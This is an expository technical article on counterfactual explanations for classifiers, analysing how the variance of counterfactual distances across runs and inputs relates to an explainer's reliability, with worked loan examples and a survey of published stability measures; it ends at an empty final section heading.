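# Variance of counterfactual distances as a measure of how reliable an explanation method is

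## Counterfactual explanations and the distance to the decision boundary

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an automated decision to come out the other way. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused them a loan because they earn £30,000 a year, and that it would have made an offer at £45,000. This example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing how the software works internally.

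In this example, the explanation puts the applicant £15,000 away from approval, which is an estimate of how close the case was. The software that searches for explanations often relies on chance, so a second search on the same application might give, say, £17,000. The variance of counterfactual distances measures how much this distance changes between searches or between applicants. People take a small variance as a sign that the explanation method is reliable, but whether they should depends partly on what the distance measures.

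### Classifier, boundary and counterfactual

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "accept" and "refuse". The input is a list of values called features, such as income, age and loan size. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the decision changes. When there are only two features, the boundary can be drawn. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) plot loan applicants by income and age and draw the boundary as a line. A 39-year-old who earns $32,000 is refused, and a raise of $8,000 would move her across the boundary.

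Her altered record, 39 years old and $40,000, is a counterfactual, which is a version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different, usually desired, class. An explainer is a procedure that produces counterfactuals for a given classifier, and a run is one execution of the explainer on one input with one setting of its randomness. Validity is the share of returned counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. Explainers sometimes return points that fail this test, so validity is checked by running the classifier on each one.

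How close a counterfactual is to the original input depends on the distance measure. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure, often written L0, counts how many features changed. L1 and L2 both depend on units, because a change of 1 counts the same whether it is a year of age or a pound of income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest an L1 distance that divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between its values and their median. This distance is robust to outliers, and minimizing it tends to leave most features unchanged.

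The choice of distance measure can change the counterfactual considerably. In one of their experiments, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and they searched for the change that would bring a student's prediction to the overall average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under the plain squared L2 distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, it had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. Only the distance measure had changed, so a counterfactual distance means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

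### The search as an optimisation problem

Ideally an explainer would return the nearest point that the classifier puts in the target class. Wachter and colleagues turn this into a problem that standard optimisers can handle:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ the candidate's score, $y'$ the desired score and $d$ the distance measure. The first term penalises the candidate for missing the desired score, and the second for its distance from the input. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to $y'$.

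An invented example with an exact answer makes this concrete. Suppose a classifier accepts an application when $3a+4b-10$ is at least 0, where $a$ and $b$ are two rescaled features, say income and savings. An applicant at $(1, 0.5)$ scores $3+2-10=-5$, a refusal. The boundary is a straight line, and *DeepFool* (2015) uses the fact that the smallest L2 change then runs perpendicular to it. Its length is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector $(3,4)$:

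$$\frac{|-5|}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=\frac{5}{5}=1.0$$

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the change as $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the weight vector. Here the change is $\frac{5}{25}(3,4)=(0.6, 0.8)$, so the nearest counterfactual under L2 distance is $(1.6, 1.3)$. Its score is exactly 0, which is just enough to change the prediction. Under L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual is $(1, 1.75)$, which leaves $a$ unchanged and raises $b$ by 1.25. The L2 solution is farther away by this measure, at $0.6+0.8=1.4$.

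The same example shows the effect of $\lambda$. With L2 as the distance and a desired score of 0, the solution lies at a distance of $1-0.02/\lambda$ from the applicant for any $\lambda$ above 0.02. With $\lambda=1$, the distance is 0.98 and the score is $-0.1$, which is still a refusal. With $\lambda=10$, the distance is 0.998 and the solution still falls short of the boundary, as it does for every finite $\lambda$. The remedy is to set the desired score slightly above 0. With a desired score of 0.1 and $\lambda=10$, the solution has a score of 0.09 and a distance of 1.018, and the classifier accepts it.

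The boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that moves the input across the boundary, 1.0 in the example. The counterfactual distance is the distance from the input to the point the run returned, here 1.018. The excess distance is the counterfactual distance minus the boundary distance, here 0.018. The excess is never negative for a valid counterfactual, but an invalid one can lie closer to the input than the boundary does, so one has to check validity before averaging any distances.

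The distance to the decision boundary depends only on the classifier, the input and the distance measure, so the explanation method does not affect it. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, kept the internal representation of the data fixed and changed only the linear classifier on top of it. This changed the counterfactuals but hardly affected accuracy.

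Excess distance depends on the explainer. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou et al., 2026) compared 27 methods, including the Wachter search and Growing Spheres, a random-sampling method. On a linear classifier for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, both methods reached full validity, with mean L2 distances of 0.162 for Wachter and 0.490 for Growing Spheres. Since the classifier was the same, at least 0.328 of the Growing Spheres distance must be excess.

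The exact boundary distance to subtract is rarely known outside simple cases. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found it by building datasets with fewer than 2,000 possible inputs and asking the classifier to classify every one.

### Two distances with the same name

"Distance to the decision boundary" can mean the distance from the input to the boundary, or the distance from the counterfactual to the boundary it has crossed. In the loan example, the counterfactual $(1.6, 1.3)$ is 1.0 from the applicant and on the boundary, so the second distance is zero. The point $(2.2, 2.1)$ is 2.0 from the applicant and 1.0 beyond the boundary.

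The distance from a counterfactual to the decision boundary is a safety margin. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an applicant told to raise their salary by £5,342.04, a figure nobody can hit exactly. Without a margin, an applicant who falls slightly short is refused the loan. Methods that aim for more robust advice therefore place counterfactuals deeper in the accepting region, which puts them further from the applicant's current position.

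The margin also differs from the excess distance, except when the counterfactual lies straight across the boundary from the input. The point $(1, 3)$ is 2.5 from the applicant, an excess of 1.5, but only 1.0 beyond the boundary, because the route to it is slanted. From here on, "distance to the boundary" means the distance from the input unless stated otherwise.

### How explainers search, and where chance enters

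Gradient descent starts from a point and moves it step by step in whatever direction lowers the objective. It can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start each run from different random values and keep the best result. Results vary between runs because of these random starts.

Genetic search has more random steps. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) generates random points on the far side of the boundary and keeps those nearest to the input. It then changes some feature values at random, swaps others between points, and repeats the process for many generations. Methods of this kind are still in use. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) ran an evolutionary explainer that returns a set of candidates with different trade-offs, and used the candidate nearest to the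 input.

Growing Spheres, introduced by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, finds counterfactuals by random sampling. It first draws points in a small ball around the input, halving the radius until none fall in the other class. It then samples in successively wider shells until a point crosses the boundary, takes the nearest such point, and undoes the smallest feature changes one by one for as long as the point stays in the other class. Because the sampling is random, the distance to the counterfactual varies between runs, and it varies less when the method samples more points per shell.

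Some explainers start from the training example nearest to the input, among those the classifier puts in the other class. NICE, the algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues, then copies that example's feature values into the input, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. If the training data and the rule for breaking ties are fixed, repeated runs return the same counterfactual.

Exact solvers treat the search as a problem in logic. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced MACE, which solves a sequence of satisfiability problems (whether any input meets a set of conditions) and guarantees that the distance it finds is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. This guarantee increases running time, but distances from repeated runs should differ by no more than the tolerance, though a solver may choose differently among equally near counterfactuals.

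Generative explainers use a network trained to model realistic records. Many search in the network's compressed representation of the data and decode the result into features. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps. Randomness can enter when the developer trains the network and when each run draws noise.

One can also ask a language model for a changed version of the input. Mayne and colleagues had language models make a prediction and then revise the input to change that prediction, and they tested each revision in a fresh conversation. The randomness comes from how the model picks each word, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) instead uses a language model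 to search for counterfactuals for a separate decision model, which the language model can query but not inspect.

### Four meanings of robustness

Papers on counterfactuals use "robustness" for several properties that have little to do with one another.

| Meaning | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across runs | The explainer's randomness | Input and classifier |
| Agreement across similar inputs | The input, slightly | Classifier and explainer |
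| Validity after retraining | The classifier | The counterfactual already issued |
| Adversarial robustness | The input, by a small change chosen to alter the decision | The classifier; no explainer is involved |

Agreement across runs has received the least attention. Jiang and colleagues sort the literature into four kinds of robustness, none of which covers it. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) include a category for sensitivity to an explainer's settings, including the random seed, but they found little such work on counterfactuals. One exception is *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations* (2023). Its genetic explainer scored only 0.175 for stability on one dataset and 0.47 on another, and the paper suggests random mutation and crossover as a cause. It does not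 call low stability a fault, since a shopper may like to see different reasons.

The word "stability" is also ambiguous. In that paper it refers to repeated runs, while in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* a stable explainer is one that gives similar counterfactuals for two similar inputs. Mishra and colleagues describe an attack that undermines the second kind of stability. Someone trains a classifier so that a gradient search reaches different local minima for two nearly identical loan applicants, and one of them receives much more demanding advice.

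Validity after retraining matters when an applicant follows the advice but the bank updates its classifier before they return. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of update. On a breast cancer dataset, 96% of those from the Wachter search remained valid after small random changes to the classifier's parameters, but only 50% remained valid after retraining from a new random start. So even for this one meaning, one has to specify the kind of update.

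Adversarial robustness is the classifier's resistance to small input changes chosen to alter its decision. It is a property of the classifier alone.

The loan example shows how the four differ. Suppose an explainer returns $(1.6, 1.3)$ for the first applicant on every run, so its runs agree perfectly. For a neighbouring applicant at $(1.1, 0.5)$, the nearest counterfactual is $(1.664, 1.252)$, only 0.08 from the first applicant's, so similar inputs also get similar advice. If the bank then retrains the model and the constant in the rule moves from 10 to 10.1, the point $(1.6, 1.3)$ scores $-0.1$, and an applicant who followed the advice exactly is refused again. Before the update, the smallest change that could flip the first applicant's decision was 1.0, and this distance doesn't depend on the explainer.

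## Choosing which variance to measure

A test of an explainer usually covers many inputs, with several runs on each. Distances vary between runs on the same input because the search involves chance, and they vary between inputs because some inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than others. Only the variation between runs shows how consistently the explainer works. A single variance over all the distances mixes the two, and the variation between inputs can easily hide the variation between runs.

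### Splitting the total variance

Let $D(i,r)$ be the counterfactual distance of input $i$ in run $r$. In this invented example, an explainer runs four times on each of three refused loan applicants. The classifier stays the same throughout, and every counterfactual is valid.

| Applicant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.0125 |
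| B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.20 | 0.0250 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.30 | 0.0500 |

The last column is the within-input variance, the average squared gap between a run's distance and that applicant's mean. For applicant A, the gaps are −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15. Their squares add up to 0.05, so the variance over the four runs is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The average within-input variance over the three applicants is 0.029.

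The between-input variance is the same calculation applied to the three means, and comes to 0.771. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up to the variance of all twelve distances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_r(D(i,r))\big]}_{\text{within: }0.029}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_r[D(i,r)]\big)}_{\text{between: }0.771}=0.800$$

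About 96% of the spread therefore comes from differences between applicants. A run typically lands about 0.17 from its applicant's mean. Someone who computed only the total variance would get a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.89 and might wrongly conclude that the explainer is erratic.

The two parts add up exactly to the total variance when every input has the same number of runs and each variance is calculated by dividing by the number of values. Statistical software often divides by one less than that number to correct for small samples. The two parts then become 0.039 and 1.156 and the total becomes 0.872, so the parts no longer add up to the total.

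The 96% depends on which applicants are in the test, so it isn't a score for the explainer. If all three applicants had been about as far from the boundary as A, the between-input variance would have been close to zero, and nearly all of the spread would have come from the runs, even though the explainer was the same.

### What each part contains

Each counterfactual distance is the boundary distance $b_i$ plus the excess distance $e(i,r)$ of that run. The boundary distance is the same in every run on an input, so it drops out of the within-input variance:

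$$\operatorname{Var}_r(D(i,r))=\operatorname{Var}_r(e(i,r))$$

If the classifier is fixed, within-input variance measures the explainer's randomness without requiring the boundary distance, which is rarely known. The average excess also cancels out, so an explainer that overshoots by the same amount in every run has a within-input variance of zero.

The between-input variance is harder to interpret. With $\bar e_i$ for the average excess on input $i$, it has three terms:

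$$\operatorname{Var}_i(b_i+\bar e_i)=\operatorname{Var}_i(b_i)+\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar e_i)+2\operatorname{Cov}_i(b_i,\bar e_i)$$

Suppose that the boundary distances of A, B and C, again invented, are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.8. Their average excesses are then 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50, and the three terms are 0.602, 0.012 and 0.157. The first term depends only on the classifier and the choice of applicants, not on the explainer. The second measures how much the explainer's average error varies between applicants. The third is positive here because the explainer overshoots more for applicants further from the boundary.

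A perfect explainer, which always found the nearest counterfactual, would still have a between-input variance of 0.602. An explainer that always gave a counterfactual exactly 3.0 away from the applicant would have a between-input variance of zero, even though A's counterfactual would be more than three times as far away as necessary. So between-input variance can fall when an explainer gets worse.

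*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes a similar point about measures that compare the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Two neighbours can get different explanations because the classifier treats them differently, not because the explainer is unreliable. An explainer that gave every input the same explanation would score as perfectly stable, even if that explanation were wrong.

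The one good use for distances from different inputs is to compare two explainers. If both run on the same inputs and classifier, subtracting one explainer's distance from the other's for each input cancels the boundary distance and leaves the difference in excess.

A third source of variation appears when the classifier changes between runs. Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, generated about 100,000 counterfactuals for classifiers trained at different levels of noise and compared them with those from a low-noise baseline. They found that even a small drop in accuracy could change the counterfactuals a great deal.

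Suppose the bank in the example retrains its classifier, and A's next four distances are 1.6, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9. The variance of all eight distances is 0.1025, about eight times the original 0.0125, yet the explainer is no more random than before. A test of the explainer therefore has to use one frozen classifier. If the effect of retraining also matters, the law of total variance applies again, with the classifier as a further level.

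### Measures in published use

The literature has no standard metric for the spread of counterfactual distances. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human judges. They sorted the proposals into 41 groups and concluded that the field lacks consensus on which metrics to use.

The group closest to within-input variance is "setup consistency", which covers how much explanations change when one repeats the procedure on the same input and classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues list 11 publications for it. Some measure the share of runs that give identical explanations. Others aggregate distances or similarities between runs, or compute the variance of a feature's weight across runs. They note that these measures are unnecessary for explainers without randomness. Sensitivity to an explainer's settings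 is a separate group, with six publications.

Counterfactual distance belongs to another group, "minimality", which has 25 publications and covers how small the suggested change is. Measuring the variance of counterfactual distances combines the repeated runs of the first group with the distance measured in the second. The review has no group for that combination.

#### Counting identical counterfactuals

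The simplest measure is whether two runs agree exactly. In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) used it as one of 9 metrics to compare 10 algorithms on 22 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer and sampled up to 100 test inputs per class, 3,925 in all. Every algorithm explained the same inputs for the same networks. The metrics included coverage (the share of inputs for which the algorithm found a counterfactual that changed the decision), L2 distance, running time and stability.

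Their stability score is 1 if two runs with the same input and network return the same counterfactual, and 0 otherwise. However, the formula as printed checks whether the signed differences between the two counterfactuals sum to zero, so it would also give a 1 to $(1.6, 1.3)$ and $(1.3, 1.6)$, whose differences cancel. Anyone who reuses the score should compare the counterfactuals feature by feature.

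The table gives the share of inputs on which the two runs agreed. ALIBIC appears twice because the benchmark included one version that uses the network's gradients and one that estimates them without access to the network's internals.

| Explainer | Categorical data | Numerical data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX, DiCE, LORE, ML-Explain, SEDC, SynAS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MACE | 100% | All but one input | 100% |
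| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% | All but 32 inputs |
| ALIBIC, reading gradients | 52% | 92% | 24% |
| ALIBIC, estimating gradients | 68% | 18% | 30% |

Some of these perfect scores probably reflect how the software handles randomness more than how reliable the search is. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which relies on random changes, yet it gave the same result every time. Mazzine and Martens point out that the explainers with less than full stability are the ones that offer no way to fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Two runs with the same seed make the same random choices, so their agreement doesn't show that the search is reliable. When a method that samples at random, such as Growing Spheres, repeats exactly on every numerical input, it is worth checking the code for a fixed seed.

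DiCE, an explainer designed to return several different counterfactuals, did much worse in a later study. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran it 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets, using it to score the importance of each feature. They counted how many of the top features the runs could rank reliably. On random forest classifiers, DiCE did no better than random scores on between 34% and 96% of inputs, depending on the dataset. This doesn't directly contradict the 2021 result, because the study used different classifiers and measured feature rankings instead of counterfactuals. But it does show that a perfect score from two runs is weak evidence that an explainer is stable.

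Exact agreement is also a crude standard. In the loan example, no two runs on the same applicant gave the same distance, so their counterfactuals must have differed. All three applicants would therefore score 0, even though C's distances vary twice as much as A's. A difference of a penny between two counterfactuals also counts the same as a difference of £10,000.

#### Graded measures

A graded measure records how much two runs differ. *LEMON* (2021), which explains why a classifier labels two database records as describing the same thing, generates two explanations per input and averages the similarity of each pair across inputs. It deliberately uses different seeds for the two explanations, which avoids the problem above.

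The consistency measure in *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in form to within-input variance. *ConceptSMILE* repeats the analysis of one unchanged image under identical settings, scoring the importance of concepts in retinal images, such as lesions and blood vessels. It then computes the variance and standard deviation of the scores, dividing by one less than the number of runs. Replacing the importance scores with counterfactual distances would give the within-input variance.

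Conti and colleagues compare whole distributions rather than single numbers. For two features, they estimate the distribution of each one's importance scores over the 50 runs and measure how much the distributions overlap. If they overlap heavily, a further run could easily reverse the order of the features. The same method works for distances. In the loan example, A's largest distance is 1.3 and B's smallest is 2.0, so A was closer to approval than B in every run. This check is useful when people use the distances to compare how close different cases were.

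Other measures use the distance between two counterfactuals instead of the distance from the input to each. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses the expected distance between the counterfactuals of an input and a slightly altered copy. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, average the distance over the counterfactuals of an input and its nearest neighbour. Both measure how scattered the recommendations are, and two counterfactuals can be far apart even when they are equally far from the input.

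### Published spreads of distance are spreads over inputs

Some papers report how much counterfactual distance varies across inputs. On their nine numerical datasets, Mazzine and Martens report that CADEX, a gradient-based explainer, has a mean L2 distance of 2.17 with a standard deviation of 2.62. Growing Spheres has a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.93, so they describe it as "much more stable".

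This sense of "stable" differs from the one measured by the paper's stability score. Both explainers gave identical results when repeated on the same numerical input, so the within-input variance in those two runs was zero. Each standard deviation therefore comes entirely from differences between inputs, including differences between datasets. The datasets had between 4 and 617 features, and L2 distances tend to be longer when there are more features to change.

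The two figures cover different sets of inputs. CADEX found counterfactuals for 1,443 of the 1,598 numerical inputs, and Growing Spheres found them for 1,242. If the inputs on which Growing Spheres failed were mostly far from the boundary, leaving them out would have reduced the mean and spread of its distances. A fair comparison would use only the inputs on which both methods succeeded.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) comes close to using the variance of distance as a measure of quality. It compares explainers by the mean and variation of a proximity score, which measures how near the counterfactual is to the input. The test used 20 inputs with one counterfactual each, so the variation is again over inputs, and the explainer's randomness can't be separated out. The classifier's confidence in its prediction was between 0.55 and 0.75 for every input, so the inputs probably lie fairly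 close to the decision boundary, which would make the spread smaller than in a random sample.

Some papers use the terms "stability" and "variance" for a different measurement. In *CONFEX* (2025), stability is the variance of the classifier's predictions at points around the counterfactual. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) defines "counterfactual stability" from the average and standard deviation of the classifier's outputs in the same kind of neighbourhood. Both measures concern whether a counterfactual is likely to stay valid after small changes to the counterfactual or the classifier. They can be computed from a single run and don't measure how much distances differ between runs.

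### Which statistic to use

Once the distances come from repeated runs on the same input, there is still a choice of how to summarise their spread. For the three applicants, four common statistics give:

| Statistic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Coefficient of variation | 9.7% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Interquartile range | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

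The **variance** suits any calculation that splits the spread into sources, because it is the only one of the four measures whose parts sum to the total. It is awkward to report because its units are squared, so if distances are in pounds, the variance is in square pounds. Squaring also gives a lot of weight to the most variable inputs. Applicant C accounts for 57% of the sum of the three within-input variances, so the average of 0.029 mostly reflects C.

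The **standard deviation** is the natural choice for reporting because it has the same units as the distance. An applicant can understand "£15,000, give or take £1,000". The summary for several inputs should be the square root of their average variance, which is 0.171 here. Averaging the three standard deviations instead gives 0.165, which no longer matches the decomposition.

The **coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It suits comparisons between inputs or datasets whose distances are on different scales, because multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change it. It can also reverse a ranking, as with applicant C, who has the largest standard deviation of the three but the smallest coefficient of variation. Which measure matters depends on whether an error of 0.2 is equally serious for someone who has to move 1.15 and someone who has to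 move 3.30.

A serious drawback of dividing by the mean is that it rewards overshooting. If the explainer added 1.0 to each of A's distances, the standard deviation would stay at 0.11, but the coefficient of variation would fall from 9.7% to 5.2%. The explainer would look more consistent only because its counterfactuals required larger changes. Dividing by the distance to the boundary avoids this problem when that distance is known. Otherwise, one can divide by something the explainer doesn't affect, such as the typical distance between two training examples. The coefficient of variation also becomes very large for inputs close to the boundary, where the mean distance is near zero.

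A paper that reported only one measure of spread could make the gap between CADEX and Growing Spheres look large or modest. CADEX's variance is about eight times that of Growing Spheres, while its standard deviation is 2.8 times as large and its coefficient of variation 1.5 times as large. All three are calculated from the same distances.

The **interquartile range** is the width of the middle half of the values, so a few extreme runs hardly affect it. Extreme runs are expected because a valid counterfactual can't be closer than the boundary but can be arbitrarily far beyond it. The CADEX distances must be skewed toward large values in this way, because their standard deviation is larger than their mean, which is impossible for non-negative values spread symmetrically around their mean.

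In another invented example, eight runs on one input give distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.4. The standard deviation is 0.12 and the interquartile range is 0.2. If the last run gets stuck in a poor local minimum and returns 5.0, the standard deviation rises to 1.27 while the interquartile range stays at 0.2.

The interquartile range therefore describes a typical run well, but it is a poor choice as the only measure of reliability because it ignores the run in which an applicant would have had to change about four times as much as in the others. A bank that makes one run per applicant would ask one applicant in eight to make that larger change. If the interquartile range is the main statistic, the largest distance should appear next to it.

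## Why a small spread is taken as a sign of reliability

A small within-input variance means that repeated runs place an applicant at about the same distance from approval. Three reasons are commonly given for treating this as a sign of reliability: an explanation should describe the classifier and not the random seed, applicants in the same position should get equally demanding advice, and a search that works should keep finding the same distance. Only the last reason links the spread to the error in the distances, and even then a search can have a small spread without working.

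### Dependence on the seed

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know how its classifier reached that decision. If the explanation changes with the random seed while the classifier and the application stay the same, it partly reflects the seed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls the requirement that identical inputs have identical explanations "consistency". According to the review, determinism is usually a design choice, so papers tend to discuss it without measuring it.

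*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much explanations vary between runs of SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP usually estimates these scores from a random sample of background records. For one refused loan applicant, the first run gave the highest scores to credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same classifier and application gave the highest scores to savings, checking account and credit history. On a larger credit dataset with a neural network, pairs of runs had different top-scoring features 43% of the time.

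If the within-input variance of counterfactual distances is $V$, the squared difference between the distances from two independent runs averages $2V$. Applicant C in the earlier example had a variance of 0.05, so two runs typically differ by $\sqrt{0.10}\approx 0.32$, about a tenth of C's mean distance.

This argument only works if the runs use different seeds, since a fixed seed hides the variation without removing it.

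An explanation can also be independent of the seed without telling the applicant anything about the classifier. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) deals with a similar problem, that different explanation methods can agree for the wrong reasons. Its criterion for robustness therefore also requires distinct explanations for distinct models. For repeated runs, this would require the distance to stay the same when only the seed changes and to change when the boundary near the applicant moves.

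### Equal treatment of similar applicants

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* describes two financially similar people whose loan applications fail. One is told to earn slightly more a month, while the other must earn much more and make other changes. The paper presents such explanations as unfair to the individual. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, similarly define individual fairness as giving people with nearly identical attributes counterfactuals that change similar features by comparable amounts.

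*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells an applicant with $4,000 in her account to increase it to $14,000. She might assume that people of similar age, income and savings also need about $10,000 more, but this can be false if the classifier is complex.

The argument directly supports using within-input variance when two applicants have identical records. They are the same distance from the decision boundary, so any difference in their counterfactual distances comes from variation between runs, and it is random which of them has to do more.

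For similar records, geometry limits how much the distances should differ. Suppose that two refused applicants, $x$ and $x'$, are a distance $d(x,x')$ apart. One way for the first to reach the boundary is to move to the second's position and take the second's shortest route from there. Her boundary distance is therefore at most $d(x,x')$ longer than his, and the same reasoning works the other way round:

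$$|b(x)-b(x')|\le d(x,x')$$

In the first loan example, the applicants at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1.1, 0.5)$ are 0.1 apart, and their boundary distances are 1.0 and 0.94. If an explainer gave two such applicants distances of 1.0 and 3.0, at least 1.9 of the longer distance would have to be excess. We can work this out without knowing either boundary distance.

The inequality requires the same distance measure for comparing applicants and for measuring changes. It also assumes that the explainer can change every feature. If it can't change age and the classifier has a sharp age threshold, a 27-year-old might need much larger changes to other features than a 26-year-old. The classifier causes this difference, so even a perfect explainer would show it.

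Small variance also can't show that the advice is fair. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) calls advice individually fair if following it would have taken the person the same effort had they belonged to a different protected group, such as another gender. In one of its examples, a classifier's decision would flip for every individual if their group changed. An explainer could report each person's exact distance on every run, and the advice would still be unfair.

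Conversely, unequal advice can have causes other than bias. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two applicants with comparable finances, one of whom is told to earn 10,000 more while the other is told to add a co-signer and improve their credit score. They take this as a sign of bias, but if the explainer uses random search, the difference could also be due to chance. Running the explainer several times on each application would help to distinguish bias from chance.

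### A search that finds the nearest counterfactual

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the same in every run, so an explainer that always found the nearest counterfactual would return the same distance each time, even if several counterfactuals were equally near.

Real explainers usually miss the nearest counterfactual by some amount, so it matters whether a small error also implies a small variance. Let $e$ be the excess distance of a run, and assume that every counterfactual is valid, so that $e$ is never negative. Assume also that the excess never exceeds some limit $M$, and let $m$ be its mean over the runs. Such a limit exists whenever the features have fixed ranges. Since $e$ and $M-e$ are both at least zero, so is their product:

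$$e(M-e)\ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^2\le Me$$

Averaging over the runs gives $\mathbb{E}[e^2]\le Mm$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=\mathbb{E}[e^2]-m^2\le Mm-m^2=m(M-m)$$

The boundary distance is constant across runs, so this also limits the within-input variance. The variance must approach zero as $m$ does. The table shows how quickly this happens for an invented limit of $M=2$.

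| Mean excess $m$ | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the mean. If one run in 200 overshoots by the full 2.0 and all the others find the nearest counterfactual, the mean excess is 0.01 but the standard deviation is 0.14. An explainer can therefore be very accurate on average and still have a noticeable spread because of rare failures.

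The bound also gives a minimum average excess of $V/M$ when the measured variance is $V$, since $m(M-m)$ is at most $mM$. If $M=2$, Applicant C's variance of 0.05 implies an average excess of at least 0.025. This is a weak guarantee, since C's actual average excess was 0.50.

The distances themselves give a better lower bound. The boundary can't be further away than the nearest valid counterfactual found in any run, so the average excess is at least the mean distance minus the smallest distance. For C, this is $3.30-3.00=0.30$, which again doesn't require knowing where the boundary is. So a large spread can prove that an explainer overshoots.

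A small spread can't prove that an explainer doesn't overshoot, because a constant overshoot gives zero variance, which makes both lower bounds on the excess zero too. Variance alone can therefore be enough to reject an explainer when it is high, but it is never enough to accept one.

A theorem about feature importance has the same limitation. Conti and colleagues measure how well runs separate neighbouring features in the ranking, and prove that this measure approaches its maximum if each feature's score converges to its true importance. But the measure would also approach its maximum if the scores converged to the wrong values, as long as those values were distinct.

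Hwang and colleagues found a practical case of this. One version of SHAP replaces the random background sample with a set of cluster centres, which greatly reduces the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, this version's top three features were much further from those of a run that used all the background data. The difference exceeded the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random sampling. The full-data run isn't an exact answer, though, and using cluster centres arguably changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

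How strongly a small variance suggests accuracy depends on where the explainer's errors come from. If they come from random starts that end in different local minima, large errors will usually produce a large spread, so a small spread is some evidence of accuracy. If the explainer is deterministic, as NICE is on fixed training data, the variance is zero whether or not the explainer overshoots, so it provides no evidence of accuracy.

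### How spread can hide deliberate selection

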